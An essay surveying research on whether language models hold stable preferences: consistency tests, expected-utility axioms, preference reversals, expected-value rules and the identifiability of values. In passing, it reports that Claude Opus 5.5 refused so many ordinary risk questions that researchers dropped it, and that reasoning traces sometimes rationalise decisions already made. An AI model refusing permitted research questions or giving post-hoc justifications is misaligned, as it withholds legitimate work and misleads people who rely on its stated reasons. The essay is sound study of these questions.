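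Thinking raised the AUC from 85.4% to 94.3% for Nano, from 93.3% to 95.4% for Mini and from 91.3% to 93.9% for Standard. But the shuffled baseline also rose for Nano and Mini, which means the fixed statements alone predicted choices better. The lead over the baseline grew by only 2.5 points for Nano and 3.8 for Standard, and shrank by 0.9 for Mini. These differences are a rough guide because scores this close to 100% leave little room for improvement, but they suggest a smaller gain than strict monotonicity does.

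It is also unclear how much the GPT-5.4 models reasoned. The researchers limited their output to 150 or 200 tokens with thinking on, compared with 3,000 for the other models. OpenAI's limits normally include hidden reasoning. If this limit did, trials with longer reasoning would have ended without a readable answer and been left out of the results.

Larger models were not reliably more consistent. Mini was more consistent than the larger Standard model with or without thinking, and Nano with thinking was more consistent than Standard without it. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that more capable models had fewer preference cycles when choosing between tasks drawn from Quora, with a correlation of −0.67 across 20 models. On a second set of tasks, the correlation fell to −0.25 and was no longer significant once they excluded models with a strong position bias. Both results can be right,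 because avoiding cycles among very different tasks is easier than keeping seven similar outcomes in order.

### Whose order is it?

Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders and GPT-5.5 checked them, so the ladders may reflect those models' values. Someone could reasonably prefer ordinary happiness to a joy intense enough to cause involuntary tears. A model with that preference would fail the test even if its choices were consistent.

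Ajayi and colleagues reply that the tested models' own choices match the order. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the higher one 97.3% of the time. If a model picks step 5 over step 4, but picks step 5 less often than step 4 against an alligator, its choices are inconsistent with each other rather than with GPT-5.5's ordering.

This answer is good on average but weaker for individual ladders. Nano without thinking picked the higher step 95.8% of the time, but it got every pair right on only 24 of the 100 ladders. With thinking, it got every pair right on 64. Part of its improvement may therefore be closer agreement with the ladders' order. The audit also left doubts about whether each step changes only the property it should. GPT-5.5 clearly approved all six steps up in only 9 of the 146 candidate ladders. Another 115 were inconclusive, and the researchers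 let those through to the other checks.

A fairer test would order the steps by the tested model's own direct comparisons, separately for thinking on and off, and then check whether its choices against the fixed statements follow that order. The score would then no longer depend on the judge's ranking, although the judge would still have influenced which ladders were kept.

### The axioms of expected utility

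Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences over gambles satisfy four axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested language models on all four axioms in *Sparks of Rationality*.

| Axiom | What it requires | How they tested it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | For any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent | Ask about the same two options in both orders. The answer must not change, and the model must not call them incomparable |
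| Transitivity | If L is at least as good as M, and M as N, then L is at least as good as N | Ask about all three pairs from a set of three options |
| Continuity | If L is better than M and M better than N, some mix of L and N is exactly as good as M | Offer a sure $20 against a p% chance of $30 and otherwise $10, raising p from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. The model should switch only once |
| Independence | Mixing L and M with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, leaves their order unchanged | Compare two gambles, then compare them again after adding the same chance of a third result to both |

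Models complied more with the axioms when thinking was on, across model families and sizes. This result means different things for different axioms. The continuity and independence questions gave the model the goal of maximising its monetary gain. An agent with that goal should switch to the gamble when p passes 50%, so these questions test whether a model can follow a goal and do the arithmetic. They can't show that it has a stable attitude to risk of its own.

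Many of the completeness and transitivity questions gave the model no goal, which makes them better evidence about its preferences. But they allowed "Indifferent" as an answer, and a model that is indifferent between everything would pass both tests. In one trace, Qwen3-8B had to choose between $20 and $30. It wrote that an AI has no preferences and can't receive money, concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", and then answered B, the $30. A scorer who looked only at the answer would see a sensible choice and miss the contradiction.

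Tak and colleagues also tried to disturb the choices by inducing emotions. They either prompted the model to pretend to feel afraid or angry, or added a pattern associated with the emotion to its internal activity. Both methods lowered compliance with the axioms slightly, and the drop was larger when the emotion was induced more strongly.

The choices themselves changed much more. With thinking on, Qwen3-4B almost never gambled when told to be afraid, however favourable the odds. It gambled more when told to be angry, even if the gamble was worth less on average than the sure amount. Tak and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more rational and also more sensitive to induced emotion, since without thinking the emotions often changed little beyond the style of the answers.

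In one moral question, option A saves one life for certain, while option B has a 25% chance of saving five lives and a 75% chance of saving three. Option B saves more lives in either case. Qwen3-4B calculated that B saves 3.5 lives on average, but chose A because it had been instructed to be afraid.

That trace looks more like following an instruction than fear, and reasoning may make a model follow the instruction more thoroughly. Adding fear to the model's internal activity, which gives it no instruction to follow, had a smaller effect, and the choices still depended on the payoffs. Either way, a model can satisfy the axioms fairly well in each mood and still choose differently in different moods.

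Some conflicts also remained with thinking on. Qwen3-4B named lower prices for selling an object than for buying it, so a trader could buy the object from the model and sell it back at a profit.

### Choosing and pricing

Lichtenstein and Slovic's reversals are a harder test, because each answer can look reasonable alone. Suppose an agent says that a safer bet is exactly as good to it as $8 for certain, and that a riskier bet is exactly as good as $10. If it prefers more money to less and its preferences are transitive, it must prefer the riskier bet, since

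riskier bet ∼ $10 ≻ $8 ∼ safer bet

An agent that chooses the safer bet has reversed its preference.

A preregistered experiment in 2026 tested four models (Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5) on 28 pairs of such bets, plus 8 pairs in which one bet was plainly better. For each pair, the models answered three separate questions, one about which bet they preferred and two about the selling price of each bet. Each question was asked ten times in each of three prompt formats, at both the lowest and highest reasoning settings, for a total of 25,920 calls.

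Every question went to a fresh conversation, so no single respondent gave both a choice and a price. The inconsistency rate is instead the chance that a randomly drawn choice disagrees with a randomly drawn pair of prices:

I = c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v

Here c is the share of choices for the safer bet, and v is the share of price comparisons in which the safer bet has the higher price, with ties counting half. If a model chooses the safer bet 80% of the time but prices it higher 35% of the time, the rate is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 59%. The rate can't fall below 45%, the difference between c and v, however one matches choices with prices.

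These are the results for the main prompt format, averaged over the four models.

| | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inconsistency rate | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chose the safer bet, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier bet, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Smallest possible disagreement | 34.2% | 27.1% |

Flipping a coin for every answer would produce disagreements 50% of the time, so the 48.4% rate alone does little to distinguish the model's answers from random ones. But coin flips would split the disagreements evenly between the two directions, whereas about four fifths of the model's disagreements ran in the direction that Lichtenstein and Slovic found in people, at both settings.

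More reasoning made the answers much steadier but did less to bring choices and prices into agreement, as the bottom row helps to show. The inconsistency rate exceeds the smallest possible disagreement because answers vary between repetitions. With more reasoning, this gap fell by three quarters, from 14.2 points to 3.6, while the smallest possible disagreement fell by only a fifth.

All four models became more consistent, Claude the most and GPT-5.5 the least. They were rarely inconsistent when one bet was plainly better, so they could compare bets in general. But a provider's reasoning setting may change more than the amount of reasoning. Visible answers were about ten times as long at the highest setting, although Gemini improved even though its answers became slightly shorter. The models may also have learned the pattern of reversals from descriptions of the original experiments.

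Naming a price may itself cause the reversals, because the question draws attention to the size of the prize. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) describes experiments that check for this kind of effect by comparing a choice made alone with the same choice as one row in a list. A researcher could similarly infer a model's price from a series of choices between the bet and various sure amounts. If the reversals disappeared, they came from naming a price.

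### Uncovering or creating

On the uncovering reading, the model has a ranking before it reasons. Its quick answers reflect that ranking with some noise, and reasoning reduces the noise. On the creating reading, the model has no such ranking, but applies some method when it reasons, such as calculating expected values. Its answers agree with each other because the method is the same each time.

Ajayi and colleagues favour the view that reasoning uncovers existing coherence rather than creating it. Turning thinking on raised GPT-5.4's strict monotonicity from 56% to 90% on outcomes about life and species, but only from 7% to 10% on religion. They argue that if reasoning created coherence, it would help most where coherence was lowest, but it helped more where some was already present.

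This argument is weak. Across the GPT-5.4 models, the gain was largest in Nano, the least coherent. Also, even if reasoning creates consistency, the gains need not be largest where coherence is lowest, because a method creates consistency only where it applies, and numbers of animals saved are easier to compare than changes in religious life. The categories are also tiny, with four ladders about life and species and one about religion.

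If reasoning only reduces noise, as the uncovering reading holds, every utility gap should grow by the same factor. Halving the noise doubles the gaps, so in the softmax form a choice rate of 60% becomes 69%, 73% becomes 88%, and 40% becomes 31%. Rates move away from 50% but never cross it, so reasoning should never overturn a clear majority of quick answers.

A model's majority choice usually stays the same when it reasons. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 moral scenarios, three times each with little or no thinking and three times with light thinking. The majority verdict changed in only 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and in 9% for Qwen3.5, the least stable model. The ethical framework the models said they used changed more often, in 9% to 19% of scenarios. But Claude used only 33 reasoning tokens on average,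 which is hardly enough to change a verdict, while Qwen3.5 used 2,639. Some of the changes may also be chance, since each majority comes from only three answers.

Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiment has more direct evidence that reasoning does more than reduce noise. Written reasoning raised κ, as less noise would, but it also changed risk aversion (β), which fell in two of the four models and rose in the other two. Less noise alone would have left β unchanged, because it would scale all the utility gaps equally. The reasoning had therefore changed how the models traded return against risk.

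A model may not have a single ranking to recover. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open-weight models compare every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks, such as judging jokes and deciding whom a runaway car should hit. Suppose a model usually picks A over B and B over C. If its choices come from one ranking with equal, independent noise, it must pick A over C at least as often as it makes both of those other choices. The models broke this condition more than chance allows in nearly every case, even when the prompt and the order of the options stayed fixed.

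GPT-OSS 20B, for example, sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. A Thurstone model can't produce that cycle, even with a different amount of noise for each person. A mixture of several rankings, in which the language model uses one of them on each occasion, often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did.

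Different rankings don't necessarily reflect different values, though. Chawla and colleagues also found mixtures in questions about city size, which is a matter of fact. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among 50 American cities in two of its rankings and 41st in another. The researchers also acknowledge that noise shared between related comparisons could look like a mixture.

A trace and an answer can also agree because the model chose the answer first and then wrote a trace to support it. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025), researchers asked Qwen3 models to compare things by a numerical property and checked whether the answers agreed with the numbers the models themselves gave. Reasoning improved the agreement, but in many traces the model seemed to choose first and then produce numbers that supported its choice. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov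 and colleagues reversed models' decisions about calling a tool by altering their internal activity, and the trace often justified the new decision instead of contradicting it.

The timing of decisions doesn't favour either reading in general. Esakkiraja and colleagues could predict the decision to call a tool before the model had written any reasoning. In *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that must decide whether to act or abstain, a probe's predictions were little better than those made from the input text alone until three quarters of the way through the trace, and became almost perfect only at the end. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) argues that a model's activity can reveal an answer before the model has decided on it, so even a successful early prediction may not mean that the decision was made early.

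So reasoning makes answers less noisy, but in at least some models it also changes the ranking. These observations would help distinguish the two readings for a particular model and set of questions.

| Observation | If reasoning uncovers a ranking | If reasoning creates it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many quick answers to each question, compared with reasoned ones | Clear majorities survive | Reasoning overturns some clear majorities |
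| Instructions to reason in different ways, such as starting with the worst outcome or with the average | Every way leads to the same ranking | Each way leads to a consistent ranking of its own |
| Choices and prices, with increasing amounts of reasoning | They converge | Each becomes steady, but they may go on disagreeing |
| Irrelevant changes of wording or mood | They matter less as the model reasons more | They can matter more, if the trace takes them up as reasons |

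The reversal experiment already covers the third row. Its results lean towards creating but don't settle the matter, because choices and prices would also disagree if pricing were a noisier way of expressing the same ranking and reasoning only partly reduced that noise. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) explains reversals in people similarly, by how hard the options are to compare. The clearest evidence against the noise explanation would be a pair of bets where a model, reasoning at length, almost always chooses the safer one and almost always prices the riskier one higher.

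The test in the second row is probably the most informative, since researchers can run it without access to a model's internals. Related work suggests that how a model answers matters. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compared the values implied by models' short and long answers, and found that the match depended on how many arguments the long answers contained. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found strong and repeatable preferences that could change radically with seemingly unimportant changes to the question. A model might pass every consistency test under each set of instructions and still rank the options differently from one set to the next.

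## When a rule of decision looks like a preference

A reasoning model often works out the average payoff of each option before choosing between, say, 10 tokens for sure and a 50% chance of 20. If it always takes the option with the higher average, it is following a decision rule, a procedure that turns a described situation into a choice. A utility function can fit those choices perfectly even if the model doesn't value tokens.

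### Two agents with the same answers

Suppose a researcher offers a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount, which varies from 5 to 15. A linear agent values every extra token equally. A rule-follower doesn't care about tokens, but multiplies each prize by its probability, adds the results to get each option's expected value, and takes the option with the larger one. Both take the gamble over a sure 9 tokens and refuse it for a sure 11. They would also agree on every other gamble over tokens, because the linear agent's average utility always equals the expected value that the rule-follower calculates.

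Both agents switch at 10, so that is their certainty equivalent. When the switch comes earlier, researchers often summarise it with the power utility function u(x) = x^r, where an r below 1 means risk aversion. Setting the utility of the certainty equivalent (CE) equal to the average utility of the gamble gives

CE^r = ½ × 20^r, so r = ln(½) / ln(CE/20)

A certainty equivalent of 7.57 gives an exponent of −0.693/−0.972, or about 0.71. For an agent that maximises a utility of this form, the exponent describes how quickly the value of extra tokens declines.

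The same exponent can come from a rule. An agent that counts any gamble as worth three quarters of its average would value the 50% chance of 20 tokens at 7.5, which also gives an exponent of about 0.71. For an even chance of 10 or 20 tokens, the power function gives a value of about 14.8 tokens, but the rule gives 11.25. Under the rule, an even chance of 10 or 11 tokens is worth less than 8, so the agent would take a sure 8 tokens over a gamble that pays at least 10. No utility function that rises with the number of tokens allows that choice.

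Parameters fitted to a rule's choices can still be informative. In *How the twain can meet*, Pachur, Suter and Hertwig (2017) simulated agents that followed simple rules. One was minimax, which ignores probabilities and takes the option with the better worst outcome. They then fitted prospect theory to the agents' choices. Prospect theory is a model of risky choice with separate parameters for how people respond to amounts, probabilities and losses. The fitted parameters reflected differences in how the rules used probabilities. In the token gamble, minimax takes any sure amount above zero, so the fitted exponent would be close to 0. That exponent accurately summarizes very cautious choices, but it doesn't measure a dislike of risk, because the agent has none.

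### Reasoning models and conversational models

Some language models follow expected value much more closely than others. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people three pairs of options, each framed once as gains and once as losses. One pair offered a choice between an 80% chance of 5,000 and a sure 3,500. They also varied the order of the options, whether the models had to explain their choice, and whether the options appeared as stated probabilities or as lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs. They compared the choices with those of an imaginary agent that always takes the higher expected payoff.

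The models fell into two groups. Among the leading commercial models, the choices of the reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) correlated with the imaginary agent's at 0.86 to 1. The correlations were below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1, whose choices depended much more on the order of the options and on whether they were framed as gains or losses. The correlation for people was only 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked options on which people tend not to maximize expected payoff.

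Ge and colleagues think mathematical training explains most of the difference between conversational and reasoning models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, behaved like a conversational model, while a version trained for mathematics behaved like a reasoning model. Other pairs of open-weight models showed the same pattern. In the Olmo 3 family, whose developers release copies from several stages of training, the difference was already present after the stage in which models learn from example answers. Paired models can differ in more than their mathematical training, so these comparisons are not controlled experiments. Still, they link expected-value choices to training in calculation, which makes more sense if the models are applying a rule than if they have come to value money.

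The utility functions that Ge and colleagues fitted show that an exponent may mean little in this situation. Their model has an exponent σ for amounts and a parameter γ for how the agent weighs probabilities. Both equal 1 for an agent that maximises expected payoff.

| Model | σ | γ | Correlation between the fit and the choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.33 | 1.16 | 1.00 |

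The fitted exponents imply that GPT-5.1 is averse to risk and Olmo seeks it. But in all three pairs, both sets of parameters imply choosing the option with the higher expected payoff. The odd exponents can still fit the choices because the unusual weighting of probabilities offsets them and three pairs are too few to rule them out. Ge and colleagues advise against treating the fitted parameters as precise estimates.

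When the models saw lists of past payoffs instead of probabilities, they all moved away from expected payoff. The leading reasoning models mostly moved a little, while the conversational models and the open-weight reasoning models moved a lot. A rule that needs probabilities is harder to apply when the question doesn't state them. But an agent with linear utility would also have to estimate the averages from the lists, so this result is consistent with either a decision rule or a preference.

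### From 7.57 to 9.49 tokens

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, gives the clearest evidence of a change over time. The team asked models to choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and each sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens, and repeated each question 50 times. They fitted a curve to the share of sure choices and took the amount at which it crossed 50% as the certainty equivalent. The axiom tests by Tak and colleagues told models to maximise their monetary gain. The basic prompt here told the model to assess which option was better for it but set no goal, so a model that maximised tokens supplied that goal itself.

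The researchers tested fifteen OpenAI models from five generations, all without hidden reasoning. Among the full-size models, the average certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The averages for smaller models changed less regularly, but by GPT-5.6 all three sizes were within half a token of what the researchers count as risk neutral.

These averages cover several ways of asking, so GPT-4.1 may not have switched at 7.57 under any of them. A model that switches at 9.5 when it calculates and at 5.64 when it doesn't would have the same average, and an exponent of 0.71 would describe neither kind of answer.

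The sure amounts rise in steps of one token, so a model that takes the gamble against a sure 9 and refuses it against a sure 10 gets a certainty equivalent of 9.49. The power formula turns this into an exponent of 0.93, which looks like slight risk aversion, but any exponent between 0.87 and 1 would produce the same choices. So would a rule of taking the option with the higher average and choosing the sure amount in a tie. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore treat a certainty equivalent of about 9.5 as neutral.

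Other models also tend to choose the sure amount at ties. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5 nano took the gamble in 99.9% of trials when its expected value was higher than the sure amount, 0.2% when it was lower, and 14% when the two were equal. Under a different procedure in the same study, it took the gamble in 44% of ties but still followed expected value in about 99% of the other trials.

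Mikaelson and colleagues also measured how much the certainty equivalents of four newer models varied when they repeated the question or changed details that shouldn't matter. They rewrote the prompt in 37 ways, from legal language to a drill sergeant's orders, and tried 30 additional sentences, such as "It is a Tuesday." The table gives some of the results in tokens.

| Model | Spread across repetitions | Change when the order was reversed | Change when all sure amounts appeared together |
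| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.950 | 1.459 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers measure variation, so higher values mean less stable choices. In one sentence, the paper describes Opus 5 as substantially more stable than the other models, but the table shows the opposite.

Models became more stable and more risk neutral over the same generations, and Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that one change explains both. If a model computes expected values and picks the larger, its certainty equivalent has to be close to 10, and rewording the question won't change the result. The older models came closer to risk neutral when they saw all the sure amounts together and when they wrote out their reasoning, which supports this explanation because both make calculating and comparing easier.

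### Computing the average and acting on it

The researchers then put the same kind of gamble into thirteen realistic scenarios, with payoffs such as tonnes of grain, years of life after a diagnosis, test scores and an AI system's processing speed. With eight versions of the token game, this made 21 conditions. They compared each model's choices in these conditions with its choices between bare sums of money of similar size and spread.

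The scenario or the token game's wording shifted the choices of GPT-4o in 10 conditions, Claude Sonnet 4 in 11 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 13. It shifted the choices of their successors (GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) in at most one condition each, a decision about a teachers' pension fund. This is the study's best evidence that the newer models follow a rule. They could have a separate linear utility for each of grain, test scores and processing speed, but a simpler explanation is that they average whatever numbers the question contains.

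Mikaelson and colleagues tested whether older models departed from expected value because they couldn't calculate it. They had other language models classify the written reasoning behind 13,538 choices of the option with the lower expected value, made by older and newer models from seven families. Most of the models stated an expected value in at least 93% of these cases, and it was rarely wrong. Older models often calculated the expected value and then let a feature of the scenario override it, while newer models more often acted on it. Among the choices that did follow expected value, the share of replies in which the model never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

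The evidence that models could already calculate expected values is weaker for OpenAI's models. GPT-4o stated an expected value in only 52% of the cases where its choice departed from expected value. Across all choices, the share of replies that stated one rose from 54% for GPT-4o to 94% for GPT-5.6, so more frequent calculation may explain part of the change in this family. The researchers also acknowledge that written reasons can be rationalisations.

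### Where the rule gives way

Claude Opus 5 often calculated a gamble's average outcome but declined to choose by it. In one scenario, the model is an AI system that can make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or accept an even chance of making 80 or 10. Opus 5 noted that the gamble's average was about 45 and took the 14, writing that "I don't think expected autonomy is the right thing to optimize here." A researcher who fitted a risk attitude to this answer would record extreme risk aversion. But Opus's stated reason was that more autonomy may not be better, which has little to do with risk. If Opus chooses for that reason, it should prefer the gamble to a certain 79 out of 100, whereas a risk-averse agent that wants autonomy would take the 79.

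Opus 5 was more cautious in nine of the thirteen scenarios than when it was given the numbers alone. Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused so many questions that the researchers left it out of their analysis. It refused the autonomy question 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first.

Several otherwise neutral models were also cautious about the pension fund, where "compute the expected value" can mean more than one thing. The fund returns either 12% or 2% a year for ten years, with equal chances. The average return is 7%. But the average final value of each dollar is ½ × 1.12¹⁰ + ½ × 1.02¹⁰, or about $2.16, the same as from a steady return of 8.0% a year. The geometric mean of the yearly growth factors gives a return of 6.9%. Mikaelson and colleagues found 82 replies that used such a specialised calculation, 74 of them about the pension fund. If a researcher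 measures every choice against the 7% average, a model that maximises average final wealth looks risk seeking, and one that uses the geometric mean looks slightly risk averse.

Higher stakes also weakened the rule. In another experiment, each gamble paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, which the prompt stated and which ranged from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10, but at $10 million it would accept a sure amount about 8% below the expected value. For Claude Sonnet 5, this discount grew from 10% to 24%. Two less advanced models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral throughout.

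A single power function can't produce this pattern because it implies the same percentage discount at every scale. Fitting GPT-5.6 Sol's choices would require an exponent of about 1 at $10 and about 0.4 at $10 million. The models may be reproducing the caution people show at high stakes, or safety training may have made them more careful as consequences grow. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that near-perfect stability in the token game is not enough to show that a model generally maximises expected value.

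Some models also changed their answers depending on who would get the tokens. Kimi K3 had a certainty equivalent of 9.60 when it chose for itself and 7.76 when it chose for a person whose preferences it had to estimate. The lower number is close to GPT-4.1's average of 7.57, but it may reflect the caution Kimi attributes to people rather than any caution of its own.

### Committing to one norm

If stability came only from expected-value calculation, models should be less stable wherever they depart from expected value. Mikaelson and colleagues found this in only some scenarios.

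In open-ended scenarios, a bad result is a smaller quantity, such as less revenue or fewer trips, with no stated consequence. In threshold scenarios, the same bad result triggers a definite event, such as a bridge closing or regulators seizing a bank. Models departed from expected value equally far in both kinds. Small changes to the prompt moved the certainty equivalent by 0.15 to 0.24 of the range between the gamble's two payoffs in three open-ended cases, but by only 0.01 to 0.06 in three threshold cases. In some open-ended scenarios, most of the movement came from adding an instruction to maximise the quantity.

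They propose that choices are stable when a scenario lets the model commit to a single norm. A bare gamble over tokens suggests maximising the average, while a threshold suggests never risking a breach. A model that adopts the threshold norm gives the same answer whatever the sure amount or the wording. In an open-ended scenario, both maximising and restraint are reasonable, so the model has to choose between them in each new reply, and a small change in the prompt can change its choice.

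The hypothesis fits these cases, but the researchers call it tentative, and it rests on three scenarios of each kind. A utility function that drops steeply at the threshold would also explain the stable choices. Suppose anyone who ends the token game with fewer than 5 tokens is out of the game, and an agent gives that outcome a utility of −40. The 50% chance of 20 tokens then has an average utility of ½ × 20 − ½ × 40, or −10, so the agent takes any sure amount of 5 or more tokens. An agent that follows the rule "never risk elimination" makes the same choices.

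Changing the odds would distinguish a utility maximiser from a rule-follower. If the chance of getting nothing falls from 50% to 1%, the average utility of the gamble is about 19.4, so the utility maximiser takes it over a sure 10, while the rule-follower still refuses. Mikaelson and colleagues used only gambles with even odds, so their results don't show which description fits the models better.

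### When traces adopt different norms

Suppose a model must choose between a sure 10 tokens and a 50% chance of 22. In 70% of its reasoning traces, it decides to maximise the average payoff and takes the gamble. In the other 30%, it decides to avoid the risk of getting nothing and takes the sure amount. Each trace fully determines the answer that follows it.

The softmax formula gives a utility gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, in favour of the gamble. This gap measures how often the model adopts each norm, and no trace contains the mild preference that it seems to show.

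A larger prize would distinguish the two explanations. Raising it from 22 to 40 tokens increases the gamble's lead in expected value from 1 token to 10. If the gap of 0.85 came from linear utility with noise, it would grow to 8.5, and the model would take the gamble more than 99.9% of the time. If the gap came from a mixture of norms, and the larger prize didn't affect which norm the model adopted, the rate would stay at 70%.

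Similar problems arise with people. In field experiments in developing countries, Harrison, Humphrey and Verschoor inferred risk aversion when they fitted a single theory, either expected utility theory or prospect theory, to all the choices. When they allowed each theory to explain part of the data, they inferred risk aversion for people who behaved according to expected utility theory but risk seeking for people who behaved according to prospect theory.

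A mixture can also produce preference cycles even though the model reasons consistently every time. Consider three gambles.

| Gamble | Average payoff | Chance of at least 10 tokens | Worst result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: 30% chance of 40 tokens, otherwise 2 | 13.4 | 30% | 2 |
| B: 90% chance of 12 tokens, otherwise 0 | 10.8 | 90% | 0 |
| C: 60% chance of 10 tokens, otherwise 5 | 8 | 60% | 5 |

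When the model ranks the gambles by average payoff, it gets the order ABC. Ranking by the chance of at least 10 tokens gives BCA, and ranking by the worst result gives CAB. Each order is transitive. If the model uses each rule in a third of its traces, it picks A over B two times in three, because A beats B on average payoff and worst result. It also picks B over C two times in three, and C over A two times in three. Its majority choices therefore form a cycle, which no utility function can account for.

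Voting theorists call this the Condorcet paradox. *Extracting preference relations from data* describes it as a central difficulty in tests of transitivity, because a group of people with transitive preferences can look intransitive as a whole. Here the group consists of separate runs of one model. The cycle still leaves the model open to the stamp dealer's trick, since the dealer can repeat a refused offer and get a new reasoning trace.

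The strength of such a cycle is limited because a single transitive order can agree with at most two of the three claims "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". In any mixture of transitive orders, the three choice rates therefore add up to at most 2, which is the upper bound in the condition that *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation* gives. The example reaches this bound. If a model made each of the three choices 70% of the time, the sum would be 2.1, and no mixture of consistent traces could explain the model's choices.

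Majority choices can also be transitive when no mixture of orders fits. Suppose a model picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C only 60% of the time. The majorities give the order ABC. But if each trace followed an order, at most 10% could put B above A and at most 10% could put C above B, so at least 80% would have to put A above C, not 60%. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) point out that passing either test doesn't guarantee passing the other. They found many violations of transitivity in 20 language models choosing between gambles. Because they read the probabilities of the first answer token, those violations can't have come from differences between written traces.

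### Whether a reliable rule is a preference

An economist who regards preferences as patterns in choices could reply that, for predicting choices, a reliably applied rule is a preference. If GPT-5.6 Sol always takes the higher average in the token game, a researcher can predict its next choice without knowing whether it values tokens. A model's caution can also carry over between tasks. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compared six models on three tasks and found that all except Grok 4 kept the same order from most to least cautious. However, the models' ranking by how strongly they responded to risk varied between tasks.

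The reply is right about new questions that call for the same rule. For other questions, it helps to know that the model is following a rule. A linear utility for tokens implies nothing about grain or processing speed, but a rule of averaging the numbers in the question correctly predicts what most of the newer models do with both. A mixture of norms can also be predictable, but only while the rate at which the model adopts each norm stays constant. We can't tell from the fitted gap of 0.85 that a sentence about safety could change that rate.

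The reply also doesn't cover claims about what a model wants. The linear agent and the rule-follower make the same choice every time, but the linear agent would be worse off if someone took its tokens away, and the rule-follower wouldn't mind.

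## Separating values from beliefs and reasoning errors

A model's choice depends on its values, beliefs and reasoning, but a researcher sees only the choice. Suppose a model takes a sure 6 tokens over a 50% chance of 22. At least three kinds of agent would do the same. The table gives the sure amount each finds exactly as good as a gamble.

| Agent | 50% chance of 22, otherwise nothing | Even chance of 10 or 20 |
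| --- | --- | --- |
| Values tokens by their square root | 5.5 | 14.6 |
| Values all tokens equally, but believes the larger prize comes up only 25% of the time | 5.5 | 12.5 |
| Values all tokens equally and believes the odds, but multiplies each prize by its probability twice by mistake | 5.5 | 7.5 |

All three agents value a 50% chance of a single prize at a quarter of the prize, so no number of questions about such gambles can show whether the model dislikes risk, distrusts the odds or miscalculates. A gamble with two positive prizes, such as an even chance of 10 or 20 tokens, can distinguish the three agents. Only the square-root agent chooses this gamble over a sure 13 tokens, and only the agent that miscalculates turns it down for a sure 10.

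An explanation is identifiable if unlimited observations could single it out. In this example, asking a better question is enough to do that, but in general no set of questions is enough.

### Any behaviour fits any values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by three things. Its policy π is what it does in every possible situation. Its reward function R, which plays the part of a utility function, gives a number to each action in each situation. Its planner p turns the reward function into a policy, and includes all the agent's false beliefs, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the policy if

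p(R) = π

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* proves that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward function it receives and always output that policy. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function. Watching the agent for longer wouldn't help, because the observer in the paper's setting already knows the whole policy.

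An agent that always takes the option with the higher average number of tokens will choose a 50% chance of 20 tokens over a sure 9. This behavior has three possible explanations.

| Agent | Reward per token | How it chooses | Reward of the sure 9 | Average reward of the gamble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational | 1 | Takes the higher average reward | 9 | 10 |
| Anti-rational | −1 | Takes the lower average reward | −9 | −10 |
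| Without preferences | 0 | Takes the higher average number of tokens, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 |

The anti-rational agent wants to avoid tokens but chooses so badly that it ends up with as many as possible. The agent without preferences is the rule-follower that computes expected values without caring about tokens. All three always make the same choice.

Any explanation of a policy π as the output of a planner p given a reward function R has an anti-rational counterpart that produces the same policy. Let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Negating both the planner and the reward function then leaves the policy unchanged, since −p(−R) = p(R) = π.

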